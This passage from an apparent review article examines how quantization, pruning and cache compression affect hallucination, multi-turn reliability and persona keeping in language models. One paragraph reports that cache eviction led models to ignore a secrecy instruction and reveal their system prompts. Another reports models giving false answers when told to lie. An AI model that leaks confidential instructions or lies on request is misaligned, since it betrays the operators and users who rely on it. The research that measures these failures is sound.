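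$$q = 2^{-b}.$$

For example, if the model stores a 4-bit fingerprint of each fact, it recognizes all the facts, but one false claim in 16 also matches by chance.

Suppose a minor composer could have been born in any of 10,000 towns. With 10 bits per fact, the model would assign about 10 wrong towns the same confidence as the right one. With 4 bits, the number of wrong towns would rise to about 625. If training gives facts and false claims equal weight, the formulas imply that the shared confidence falls only from 0.999 to 0.94, so it would hardly reveal the increase. A confidence cutoff doesn't help, because any cutoff that keeps the facts also keeps the false claims that share their confidence.

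A model can avoid more false answers by rejecting some facts. For models that only accept or reject each claim, a second theorem quantifies this tradeoff. With 4 bits of memory per fact, a model can accept every fact along with 6 percent of the false claims, or half of the facts along with about 0.1 percent of the false claims. As the set of claims grows, the memory needed to accept no false claims grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

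Guo and Li also trained very small transformers, with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters, to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the real ones. Their scores came within about 12 percent of the theoretical minimum. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on invented ID numbers or real book numbers, its scores came within 14 to 22 percent of the minimum.

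This is a theorem about an idealised task, and none of the experiments compressed a finished model. The theorem describes the best possible model for each memory budget, whereas rounding damages a model that was trained with a larger budget. Real facts also support one another, and developers train chat models to decline some questions. The result gives a good reason to expect false answers when memory is too limited, but it doesn't show how many a 4-bit model will give.

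### Invented software packages

Some of the largest measured increases in hallucination come from a test of code models. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen models for commands that install packages, which are reusable pieces of code, in the programming language Go. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to run the command.

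The researchers used 5,435 prompts based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, 974 on short programming tasks from MBPP, and 1,746 on descriptions of existing Go packages. They quantized each model to 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes. They counted a package as invented if its web address did not respond.

In the most extreme case, the 0.5-billion-weight model invented 53.58 percent of the packages it named on MBPP at full precision and 98.78 percent at 4 bits. The table gives this percentage for the other models.

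| Qwen model | Stack Overflow, full precision | Stack Overflow, 4-bit | MBPP, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.6 | 96.1 | 98.8 |
| 1.5B | 46.2 | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| 3B | 33.3 | 92.1 | 97.6 |
| 7B | 34.0 | 10.2 | 80.2 |
| 14B | about 30.5 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed the Stack Overflow rate by less than 2.5 points in every model except the 3B one. At 4 bits, the 14B model did much better than the 0.5B and 3B models, but the damage did not shrink steadily as the models got larger.

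The 7B model seemed to improve on the Stack Overflow prompts, where its 4-bit copy invented a smaller share of the packages it named. But the copy named only 1,655 packages, compared with 4,185 for the parent, and the number of real ones fell from about 2,760 to 1,490, so it gave less useful help. On the other two sets of prompts, the 4-bit copy invented a larger share than the 8-bit copy (80 against 70 percent on MBPP, and 60 against 51 percent on the package descriptions). Haque and colleagues conclude that quantization "consistently" increases invented packages, which is too strong given the 7B result on Stack Overflow and the 1.5B model's slight improvement there at 8 bits.

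Some of the increase comes from badly formed commands. In the 4-bit 1.5B model's Stack Overflow answers, 1,372 of roughly 4,750 invented packages were file paths. A file path is a useless answer, but an attacker can't register it as a package. The test can also count a real package as invented, because Go can sometimes download a package whose web address doesn't respond. Haque and colleagues acknowledge this problem and plan to run the install commands in future work.

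The study covers one model family, one quantization library and one programming language. It shows that 4-bit quantization can make small models nearly useless for recalling exact names, but it provides less evidence about the larger models that programmers are more likely to use. Jang and colleagues also found more hallucinations at 4 bits in an agent that uses tools.

### True statements and common misconceptions

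Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested a wider range of models with a framework they call TruthfulnessEval. It covers three kinds of truthfulness:

- **Logical reasoning.** The model labels simple statements as true or false, such as which country a city is in. It also labels negated statements and pairs joined by "and" or "or".
- **Common sense.** The model labels 4,450 statements, many of them ambiguous or controversial.
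- **Imitative falsehoods.** The model answers TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs.

Fu and colleagues compared 16-bit originals, with 7 to 72 billion weights, to 4-bit copies made by GPTQ or AWQ and 2-bit copies made by AQLM, which represents groups of weights with entries from learned tables. Some of the 2-bit copies were tuned further after quantization.

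At 4 bits, accuracy on simple, negated and "and" statements stayed within 5 points of the original model's in all but one case. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B compressed with AWQ, which fell from 92 to 74 percent on "and" statements, although the GPTQ copy scored 93 percent. At 2 bits, the results depended on the format and the size of the model. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B labelled 49 percent of negated statements correctly, no better than guessing, while another scored 92 percent, close to the original's 93. Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2 points on negated statements.

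These statements are an easy test of factual memory, because the model only has to recognize well-known facts and can guess right half the time.

TruthfulQA measures something narrower than its name suggests. A model can fail a question about swallowing chewing gum because it learned the popular myth too well, not because it lost a fact. Compression could in principle weaken the myth along with the truth. The result also depends on the scoring mode, of which researchers use several:

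- **MC1** is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct option a higher probability than every false one.
- **MC2** adds up the probability the model gives to all the true options, as a share of the total over all options.
- **Truth and information scores** come from a judge that reads free answers. A model that always replies "I have no comment" scores 100 percent for truth and zero for information.
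- **BLEURT** is a learned measure of how closely a free answer resembles a reference answer.

On Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit quantization lowered MC1 and MC2 by about 2 points each. The judge, GPT-4o, rated 67.8 percent of the free-form answers from the original Llama-2-13B as truthful, compared with about 64.5 percent of those from its 4-bit versions. DoLa, a decoding method that uses differences between the predictions of earlier and later layers, recovered part of this loss.

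In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues also found mostly small changes in the MC2 scores of Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the method and software, and Llama-3.1-405B lost at most 1.2 points. The paper describes quantized models as struggling to detect hallucinations, but these figures hardly support that.

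TruthfulQA scores may change so little partly because the test is insensitive to damage from compression. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B lost 25.3 points on school mathematics and 16.5 on a test of common sense, but only 1.9 on TruthfulQA's MC2 score.

After pruning, the scoring modes can move in opposite directions. Ning and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune six models in two ways, once in the 2:4 pattern and once by removing 50 percent of the weights in no fixed pattern. MC1 scores fell in all 12 pruned copies, while similarity to the reference answers rose in 11. The table shows four of the models under 2:4 sparsity. Higher (or less negative) BLEURT scores mean greater similarity.

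| Model | MC1, parent | MC1, pruned | BLEURT, parent | BLEURT, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 28.5% | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.1% | 35.0% | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 44.4% | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4% | 42.8% | −0.63 | −0.64 |

Ning and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher BLEURT scores as improved truthfulness. They suggest that the pruned models' answers had become more similar in style to the reference answers. A false answer can closely resemble a true one, since "gum stays in your stomach" and "gum does not stay in your stomach" share most of their words.

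Fu and colleagues found a similar split at 2 bits. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.7 points on MC1, but its combined score for truth and information rose from 16.5 to 26.4 percent. The share of truthful answers stayed near 60 percent, while the share of informative answers rose from 27 to 44 percent. On the combined score alone, 2-bit quantization appears to have improved the model.

### Do the activations still separate true from false?

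A compressed model can give a false answer even when it still has the relevant information. Fu and colleagues added instructions to their true-or-false questions, using 18 wordings, some telling the model to be honest and some telling it to lie. The instructions to lie often turned correct answers into false ones.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations just before it answered. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing the statements. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifiers were right nearly all the time for both the parent and its 4-bit AWQ copy. They were about as accurate when the researchers told the model to lie as when they told it to be honest.

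Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models can keep truthful internal representations and still give false answers under misleading prompts. The experiments support this, but the uncompressed models also gave false answers when told to lie. The abstract describes quantized models as "more susceptible" to such prompts, but the paper reports the same instability at 16, 4 and 2 bits. A model that lies on request is also following an instruction, which is different from getting a fact wrong.

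Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained similar classifiers on 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test items came from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's question-and-answer pairs, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and simple made-up statements. Aiersilan scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. Using a single layer, usually near the middle of the model or somewhat later, the classifiers scored between 0.904 and 1.

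Methods that look for disagreement among several sampled answers scored no higher than 0.541, but the comparison was unfair to them. The classifiers used the model's activations for answers supplied by the benchmarks, while the sampling methods measured how much the model's own answers varied. That variation is weak evidence of whether a supplied answer is true. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch.

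The supplied answers also limit what the high scores mean for users. Language models wrote HaluEval's false answers, so a classifier may partly detect the style of those answers. The study also didn't test the full-precision parent models, so it can't show whether quantization weakened the signal. It does show that a detector that reads activations can work on a 4-bit model, at least when the answers come from another source.

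### Summaries of a supplied text

In summarization, the facts are in the prompt, so Guo and Li's memory limit doesn't apply in the same way. Jaiswal and colleagues' pruned models could still use supplied documents, but pruning might make a model worse at following the text.

Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, found that pruned models usually appeared to hallucinate less than the originals. They used SparseGPT and Wanda to remove half the weights of five models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The models then summarized news articles, legal texts and reports of medical trials. Automatic measures estimated how well the source supported each summary. One checked whether each sentence followed from the document. The estimated risk of hallucination was significantly lower after pruning in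 284 of 300 comparisons.

People also compared each parent model's summaries of 100 news articles with those of its copy, which SparseGPT had pruned in the 2:4 pattern. The table shows how many times they judged each model's summary to be worse.

| Problem | Llama-2-7B parent | Pruned | Mistral-7B parent | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| More important omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
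| More repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

The improvement for Llama is unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is 6.4). For Mistral the statistic is only 0.2, so chance could explain the difference. Chrysostomou and colleagues chose these two models because the automatic measures showed the largest benefit for Llama and the smallest for Mistral.

They propose that pruning removes knowledge from the weights, which makes the model rely more on the document. For example, a model with less stored knowledge about a boxer would have less to add when summarizing an article about him. In support, they found that summaries from heavily pruned models shared more wording with the source, and that greater overlap usually went with lower estimated hallucination risk.

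Copying is a plausible but incomplete explanation. In the Llama 2 models, overlap with the source fell until sparsity reached about 30 percent, even though the estimated hallucination risk was already falling, so copying can't explain that part of the improvement. Copying also makes summaries look good on the automatic measures, because a sentence copied from the document always follows from it. A model that leaves out more also has fewer chances to make a mistake. The human ratings suggest that the pruned Llama hallucinated less but omitted and repeated more.

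A later test found the opposite effect with a different kind of pruning. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examines the removal of whole experts, which are separate groups of weights within a model. On general news, hallucinations rose steadily as more experts were removed. The average hallucination rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS rose from 1.3 to 11.1 percent when 37.5 percent of its experts were removed. On biomedical text, the domain the study focused on, rates stayed largely stable until 50 to 62.5 percent of the experts were removed.

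Standard scores for news summaries did not reflect the damage from pruning. Two common measures of similarity to a reference summary stayed within 2 percent of the unpruned models' scores at up to 62.5 percent pruning. At that level, the models tended to repeat themselves, and most wrote longer summaries that were no more faithful to the source. Extreme pruning could also artificially lower the relative hallucination rate as the summaries broke down.

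The two studies differ in their models, their measures and what they removed, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they show that pruning doesn't always make summaries more faithful. Both examined pruning, so they don't show how quantization affects summaries.

### Which hallucination tests have researchers used?

TruthfulQA is the most common benchmark in these studies, despite its narrow subject and conflicting scores. Von Rad and colleagues instead tested pruned, quantized and distilled models with TrustLLM, a broader suite that includes tests of misinformation and hallucination. Aiersilan used HaluEval only to test detectors, so those results don't show how often the compressed models hallucinate.

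*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also tests hallucination detection, using short answers and full sentences from models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. According to the paper, earlier work largely overlooked hallucination in quantized models.

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions whose scoring separates wrong answers from questions the model declines to answer. It would help show whether, when compression removes knowledge, a model gives more wrong answers or declines more often. The test suites of Fu, Lee and Ning and their colleagues do not include it.

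Those suites also lack a long-form factuality test, in which a program splits a long answer into separate claims and checks each one. Such a test would detect errors that build up over a long reply.

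## Does the damage grow over a conversation?

Errors can also build up from one reply to the next, because a chat model's input includes its own earlier answers. If a compressed model names the wrong town in its second reply, later replies may build on that mistake. But there is little evidence that compressed models fall further behind the original models as a conversation goes on. In two-turn tests, 4-bit copies usually lost more in the second turn than in the first, though the difference was often within the noise in the scores. Deleting parts of the stored conversation does much clearer damage, which appears as soon as there are earlier turns to delete.

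### How one token changes the rest

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, traced poor chat replies to single changed tokens. They asked Mi:dm-7B, a Korean and English chat model, to explain the circle of fifths, a chart of musical keys. The original 16-bit model called it a "musical diagram". A 4-bit AWQ copy began with the same six words, then wrote "visual" instead of "musical" and went on to describe a circle divided into 360 degrees.

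The parent assigned "musical" a much higher probability than "visual", 46 percent against 15 percent. The copy assigned them 17 and 32 percent, so the logit margin between the two words moved by about 1.75. Lee and colleagues did not divide the weights into small groups, so their 4-bit rounding was coarser than usual.

After the first changed token, the copy's text can diverge further from the parent's because of the token itself, the small errors already in the KV cache, and the rounding errors in every later step. Lee and colleagues switched these three causes on and off in all eight combinations for 1,000 instructions and measured how much the wording still overlapped with the parent's. The changed token had a much larger effect than the other two. So even if the full-precision model took over after that token, it would write something quite different from its original reply. However,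 word overlap does not measure quality, and a different reply can be just as good.

Their remedy, quantization-aware direct preference optimization (QDPO), trains the copy to favor the parent's replies over its own, which widens the margin between the copy's two most likely tokens. When GPT-4 compared replies on MT-Bench, it preferred the parent in 69 percent of comparisons with a round-to-nearest copy of Mi:dm-7B, 58 percent with an AWQ copy and 40 percent with a QDPO copy. On Vicuna-7B, QDPO did no better than AWQ, at 44 percent each. The QDPO copy of Mi:dm also had a higher perplexity on English text than the AWQ copy (15.55 against 14.23), even though it lost fewer comparisons. The comparisons cover both turns together, so they show that the copies' replies were worse overall, but not whether they got worse from one turn to the next.

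### The arithmetic of 20 turns

Suppose a model makes an error in a share $p$ of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one error in $n$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a parent model makes an error in 1 percent of its replies and its compressed copy in 2 percent, the parent has an 18 percent chance of making at least one error over 20 turns, and the copy has a 33 percent chance. The difference between them grows from 1 percentage point after one turn to 15 after 20 because a longer conversation has more replies that could contain an error. The copy's twentieth reply is no more likely to contain an error than its first. The damage itself would grow only if the copy's error rate rose faster than the parent's during the conversation.

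Errors on different turns are probably not independent, because one error can cause others. Suppose the error rate is 1 percent per turn until the first error and 10 percent on every turn after it. The chance of at least one error in 20 turns is still 18 percent, but the expected number of errors rises from 0.20 to 0.36. By the last turn, the average error rate across conversations is 2.6 percent.

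Errors can also cluster because some conversations are harder than others. If a tenth of conversations have an error rate of 10 percent per turn and the rest have none, the average is again 1 percent, but only 9 percent of conversations contain an error within 20 turns. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a model's earlier behaviour carries over into later turns when the topics are similar, but that this largely disappears when the topics change.

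### Uncompressed models also get worse

If a compressed model does badly in its tenth reply, the original model might have done just as badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics. It split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. On average, the models scored 39 percent lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95 percent of the original score, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop.

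The models mostly became less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that scores near the top of the range fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had enough information, then relied too much on their own wrong answers. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the drop, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference.

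Strong models lost about the same share of their performance as weak ones. Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5 percent of its single-turn performance and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5 percent. So a model somewhat weakened by compression won't necessarily lose a larger share of its score over a conversation.

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual accuracy with 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each asked once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The model wrote all the earlier answers itself. After a conversation, most models gave less factual answers and contradicted the reference answers more often. Qwen2.5-7B's factual score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its answers, fell from 19.9 to 17.7 percent.

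The main cause was wrong information in the models' earlier answers. On 100 finance questions, Chen and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier answers with answers people had written from evidence. The model then did better on the final question than when it was given that question alone. In another experiment, they altered the turn before each of 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well. A false statement on the same subject did the most harm. Lengthening the conversation only slightly affected factual accuracy.

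This gives a good reason to expect compression damage to compound, since a copy that gets more facts wrong early on has more of its own errors to read later. But Chen and colleagues did not compare compressed models with their parents. Such a comparison needs the gap at each turn $t$,

$$G_t = S_{\text{parent},t} - S_{\text{copy},t},$$

where $S$ is the score. The damage grows if $G_t$ rises with $t$. Because both scores usually fall, researchers should also report retention. If a parent scores 90 and its copy 80 in a single turn, and both then lose 39 percent, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 while retention stays at 0.89.

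Longer text could widen the gap between compressed and uncompressed models even without earlier mistakes. Li and colleagues tested models on finding items in long texts and answering questions about several documents. With 3-bit weights, accuracy fell more on texts of at least 4,000 tokens than on shorter ones. With 4-bit weights, most models stayed within 2 percent of the uncompressed versions at both lengths.

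### What MT-Bench shows in two turns

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, role-play, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up, which the model answers with its first reply in context. In one pair, the model outlines a blog post comparing two smartphones, then rewrites the same content as a limerick.

Two studies from 2024 compared the turns using GPT-4's scores out of ten and reached different conclusions. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization did more harm in the second turn. They reported a loss of up to 10 percent for Llama-2-70B, but their scores show a 13 percent loss for the 4-bit GPTQ copy, which fell from 7.35 to 6.39. The table gives the change from the parent's score in the first turn, then in the second.

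| Model | GPTQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | bitsandbytes, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.02 / +0.04 | −0.22 / −0.51 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.13 / −0.24 |
| Llama-2-13B | +0.09 / −0.08 | +0.06 / −0.17 | +0.01 / −0.15 | +0.34 / +0.25 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.07 / −0.34 | −0.29 / −0.96 | −0.25 / −0.73 | −0.18 / −0.64 |
| Yi-6B | −0.01 / −0.20 | −0.22 / −0.67 | −0.08 / −0.10 | −0.21 / −0.48 |
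| Yi-34B | −0.28 / +0.19 | −0.34 / −0.12 | −0.30 / −0.37 | −0.42 / +0.03 |

Of the 15 copies at 4 bits, 13 had a worse change on the second turn than on the first, and on average the copies fell a further 0.22 points behind their parents. The 8-bit GPTQ column gives an idea of the noise. Those copies flipped almost none of their exam answers and should chat nearly as well as their parents, yet their scores moved by as much as 0.34 points. The 15 results are also not independent, because all three copies of a model are compared with the same parent score. If GPT-4 scored the parent's second replies too high, all three copies would seem to have declined. The results for Llama-2-70B stand out from the noise, but most of the others do not.

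Li and colleagues reported no marked difference between the turns for most models, but at 3 bits their scores for two Llama 2 chat models fell more in the second turn. With plain rounding, Llama-2-13B lost 0.34 points in the first turn and 0.79 in the second, and Llama-2-70B lost 0.40 and 0.87. With AWQ, the 13B model lost 0.01 points in the first turn and 0.86 in the second, while the 70B model gained 0.12 in the first and lost 0.55 in the second. At 3 bits, most of the models they tested began to repeat sentences.

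These results are weak evidence that the loss is larger in the second turn, at least for models of that period, but they do not show why. The follow-up is a different and often harder task than the first question, so a copy might do worse on it even in a fresh conversation. Asking the same question both alone and after several turns, as KnowMT-Bench does, avoids this problem.

Two turns also give only one step from which to judge a trend, so a gap that opens once and then stays the same can't be distinguished from one that would keep widening for 20 turns. Li and colleagues wrote that the effect beyond two turns was unknown. According to Laban and Hayashi, tests like MT-Bench, where a judge can score each turn separately, overestimate how well models handle conversations in which the user reveals the task gradually.

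### Compressing the conversation itself

Compressing the KV cache can damage a conversation even if the weights are intact. Quantization keeps the cache entries but stores them less precisely. Eviction deletes the entries for some tokens, so the model can no longer use those words even though the user still sees them on the screen.

Li and colleagues found about the same damage in both turns, with one exception involving a quantized cache. When they reduced Llama-2-13B's cache from 8 to 3 bits, the model's score fell by 0.31 points in the first turn and 1.19 in the second. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-2-70B scored within 0.01 points of the original model in the first turn and 0.33 below it in the second. The larger drop makes sense because in the second turn the model depends on the cache for the earlier question and answer.

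*SemKV* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of compounding. It quantized the cache to about 2.3–2.8 bits and found a small but statistically significant loss on MT-Eval, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue. The loss varied little across this range. It was greatest on the task that depended most on the model's earlier answers, and it did not correspond to the number of tokens written. This suggests that errors spread through the text, because each reply builds on earlier replies that were already slightly altered. But this evidence is indirect, and it covers compression of the cache rather than the weights.

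Eviction can delete one instruction and leave another in place. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The system prompts, which are the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, had one part telling the model not to reveal its instructions and another telling it how to write its replies. Some methods deleted more of the secrecy part, and with these the models kept following the writing part well after they had begun to ignore the secrecy part and reveal the prompt. Reversing the order of the two parts changed which one the models followed less well. Spreading the deletions more evenly across the instructions reduced the problem. These were tests of single replies, but system prompts matter throughout a conversation and often contain the persona a model is supposed to keep.

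In a longer conversation, the software may compress the same material repeatedly. If each pass kept half of every part, an eighth of the opening would remain after three passes. *FlowKV* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed compressing each turn only once and tested this on Multi-IF, which adds instructions over three turns. The table shows the percentage of these instructions that Llama-3.1-8B followed when the eviction methods removed half of the cache at each pass.

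| Cache | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Gap to full cache, turn 2 | Gap, turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 64.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| SnapKV | 37.1 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| ExpectedAttention | 36.3 | 30.5 | 28.2 | 26.1 |
| StreamingLLM | 33.9 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 27.7 |
| SnapKV with FlowKV | 61.9 | 55.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The gap opened in the second turn and did not widen in the third. The same was true of all eight combinations of model and eviction method that Liu and colleagues tested without FlowKV. Retention with SnapKV still fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.52, because the full-cache score was also falling.

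Repeated compression, which Liu and colleagues blame for the damage, cannot explain most of it. By the second turn, the software has compressed the first question and answer only once with either approach, and the system prompt is the only text it has compressed twice. Yet FlowKV already recovers 25 of the 27 points that SnapKV loses. How the software chooses what to delete probably matters more here than how often it compresses.

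Many tests of eviction make choosing what to keep look easier than it is. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* that the usual procedure puts the final question into the text before compressing it, so the eviction method can keep whatever the question asks about. In a real conversation, a user may mention a penicillin allergy on Monday and ask about medicine on Friday, and the software has to choose what to keep before the question is asked.

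Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds, in which the user mentioned two important personal facts in passing, one in round 3 and one in round 16. They kept 20 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's cache and asked about the facts at the end.

| Eviction method | Recall, question visible during compression | Recall, question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None (full cache) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SnapKV | 0.83 | 0.01 |
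| Single-token probe | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| H2O | 0.09 | 0.00 |

SnapKV and the probe rank old text by how much attention the most recent tokens pay to it, so a passing remark from many rounds ago scores low. H2O adds up attention over the whole conversation, which helps, but not enough. The conversations filled about 161 blocks of cache, and the software kept 32. It reserved about 25 of these for the opening and the latest text, leaving seven for everything else. The blocks with the personal facts ranked between 16th and 59th. H2O's recall rose to 0.43 when it could keep 40 percent of the cache and to 0.80 at 60 percent, but compression saved much less memory at that level.

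When the model failed because part of the conversation had been lost, it asked the user to supply the missing fact again in 196 of 198 cases and never invented a different one. By contrast, compression that damages facts in the weights can lead to confident false answers. Zhu and colleagues raised recall from zero to 0.51 by saving important facts in a separate list and restoring them when the question came. This method failed whenever the model had not identified a fact as worth saving.

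### Beyond two turns

No published study appears to have measured topic drift or self-contradiction in weight-quantized models over more than two turns. Researchers have compared compressed models with the original models in role-play and in agents that use tools, but those tests don't measure drift or self-contradiction.

Studies of uncompressed models provide ways to measure drift, but their results conflict on whether it keeps growing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares the meaning of each turn with that of the opening and finds that conversations between two models keep moving further from their first topic. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift levels off in rewriting tasks and in the simulated customer-service conversations of the benchmark τ-bench. Reminding the model of its goal reduced the drift. If compression raised the level at which drift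 settles, a compressed model would show more drift than the original throughout a long conversation, but the gap would stop widening after a few turns.

There is also a little evidence on whether quantization changes how strongly a model's earlier answers influence its next ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured this influence in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights and in 4-bit copies of them. Most results were similar, but one measure was about half as large in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B. If quantization leaves the influence about the same, any compounding in a 4-bit copy would come mainly from having more errors in its earlier answers.

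An experiment could test this by having the parent and the copy each hold a 20-turn conversation, then swapping the transcripts before the final question. The damage would be in the text if the parent also did badly after reading the copy's transcript, and in the copy's weights if the copy did badly even after reading the parent's.

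## Do compressed models keep an assigned persona?

A persona is a character, role or set of traits, such as a patient tutor or a vampire from a novel, that a user or developer asks a model to keep throughout a conversation. In published tests, 4-bit quantization usually does little harm to role-play, while pruning does a lot of harm. Personas fade over long conversations even in uncompressed models, and there is no convincing evidence that quantization makes them fade faster.

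### Questionnaires, judges and word counts

Researchers usually give the model a personality questionnaire, have a judge rate its role-play, or analyse features of its writing.

Most questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model rates statements such as "is talkative" from 1 to 5, and researchers compare the totals with the traits in the prompt. The test takes little effort to run or repeat, but it measures only how the model describes itself. If the prompt contains the word "introverted", a model can correctly give "is talkative" a low rating and then write like an extrovert.

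*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how models with no assigned persona described themselves with how they behaved. Each model rated itself 30 times on 300 items about typical chatbot habits, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and people's ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

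Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that Big Five scores did not predict how 11 models behaved in four tasks. Asking a model what it intended to do in a specific task predicted its behaviour better when the question came in the same conversation as the task, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the tasks. Persona prompts made the models' answers more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those answers. A compressed model could therefore keep a perfect questionnaire score after it had stopped behaving like its assigned persona.

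Judged role-play is closer to what users care about, because the judge reads the replies themselves. But a low score may mean either that the model fell out of character or only that it wrote badly. Model judges also make mistakes. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether they could tell which character was speaking in a dialogue, and concluded that they were not yet "human enough" to judge role-play. In *CPO* (2025), the best of three judges picked the better dialogue in 73.9 percent of the pairs on which all five human annotators agreed, where guessing would give 50 percent. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that on a different role-play test, scores from a newer judge, GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

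Linguistic analysis measures features of the text itself, without relying on a judge or the model's description of itself. A program called LIWC counts words in categories such as pronouns and positive emotions, while an embedding model turns a text into numbers that represent its meaning. Either can show that two personas produce different texts, but not that each text suits its persona. The results also depend on which features are measured. In life stories that GPT-4.1 wrote from personality profiles, *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between expressed vulnerability and the trait of emotionality, but almost none between any trait and sentence length. *Secret Keepers* (2024) found that some known links between people's word use and their personality disappeared when a language model rewrote their texts. Word counts also leave out the dialogue around a reply,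 as *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) points out, so an angry line counts the same whether or not the scene calls for anger.

### Personas fade without compression

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured how well seven uncompressed models kept a persona over more than 100 rounds of conversation. Six of the models had 4 to 49 billion weights, and the size of the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is not public. The models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan.

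The researchers generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten points, and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them compare a model's answers after 0 rounds, about 50 rounds and the whole conversation without generating a new conversation for every question. A judge model also rated the replies in the conversations for knowledge of the character, style, and staying in character.

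All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted ordinary help. The models went back to the way they write with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. The researchers identified word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from default ones, and found 41 percent fewer of them by the last round. Larger models lost less, but even the largest declined significantly.

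A compressed model that drifts out of character may be drifting no more than the uncompressed original does. As with factual accuracy over a conversation, only a widening gap between the two models would be evidence that compression does harm.

### The LG Electronics study

Wang, Fashandi and Ferreira (2024), at LG Electronics' laboratory in Toronto, ran the most direct test of quantized personas over many turns. *Investigating the Personality Consistency in Quantized Role-Playing Dialogue Agents* covers Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B at 16 bits, Q8_0 and Q4_0. Q4_0 is a simple GGUF level with 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization.

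Wang and colleagues built on a method from Frisch and Giulianelli's *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024), which combines a questionnaire with LIWC analysis of a personal story. That study covered only two personas and one round of interaction. Wang and colleagues gave each of the Big Five traits a high and a low setting, which makes 32 profiles, and grouped these into 16 pairs of opposites. One model in a pair might be introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience, while its partner was the opposite on every trait.

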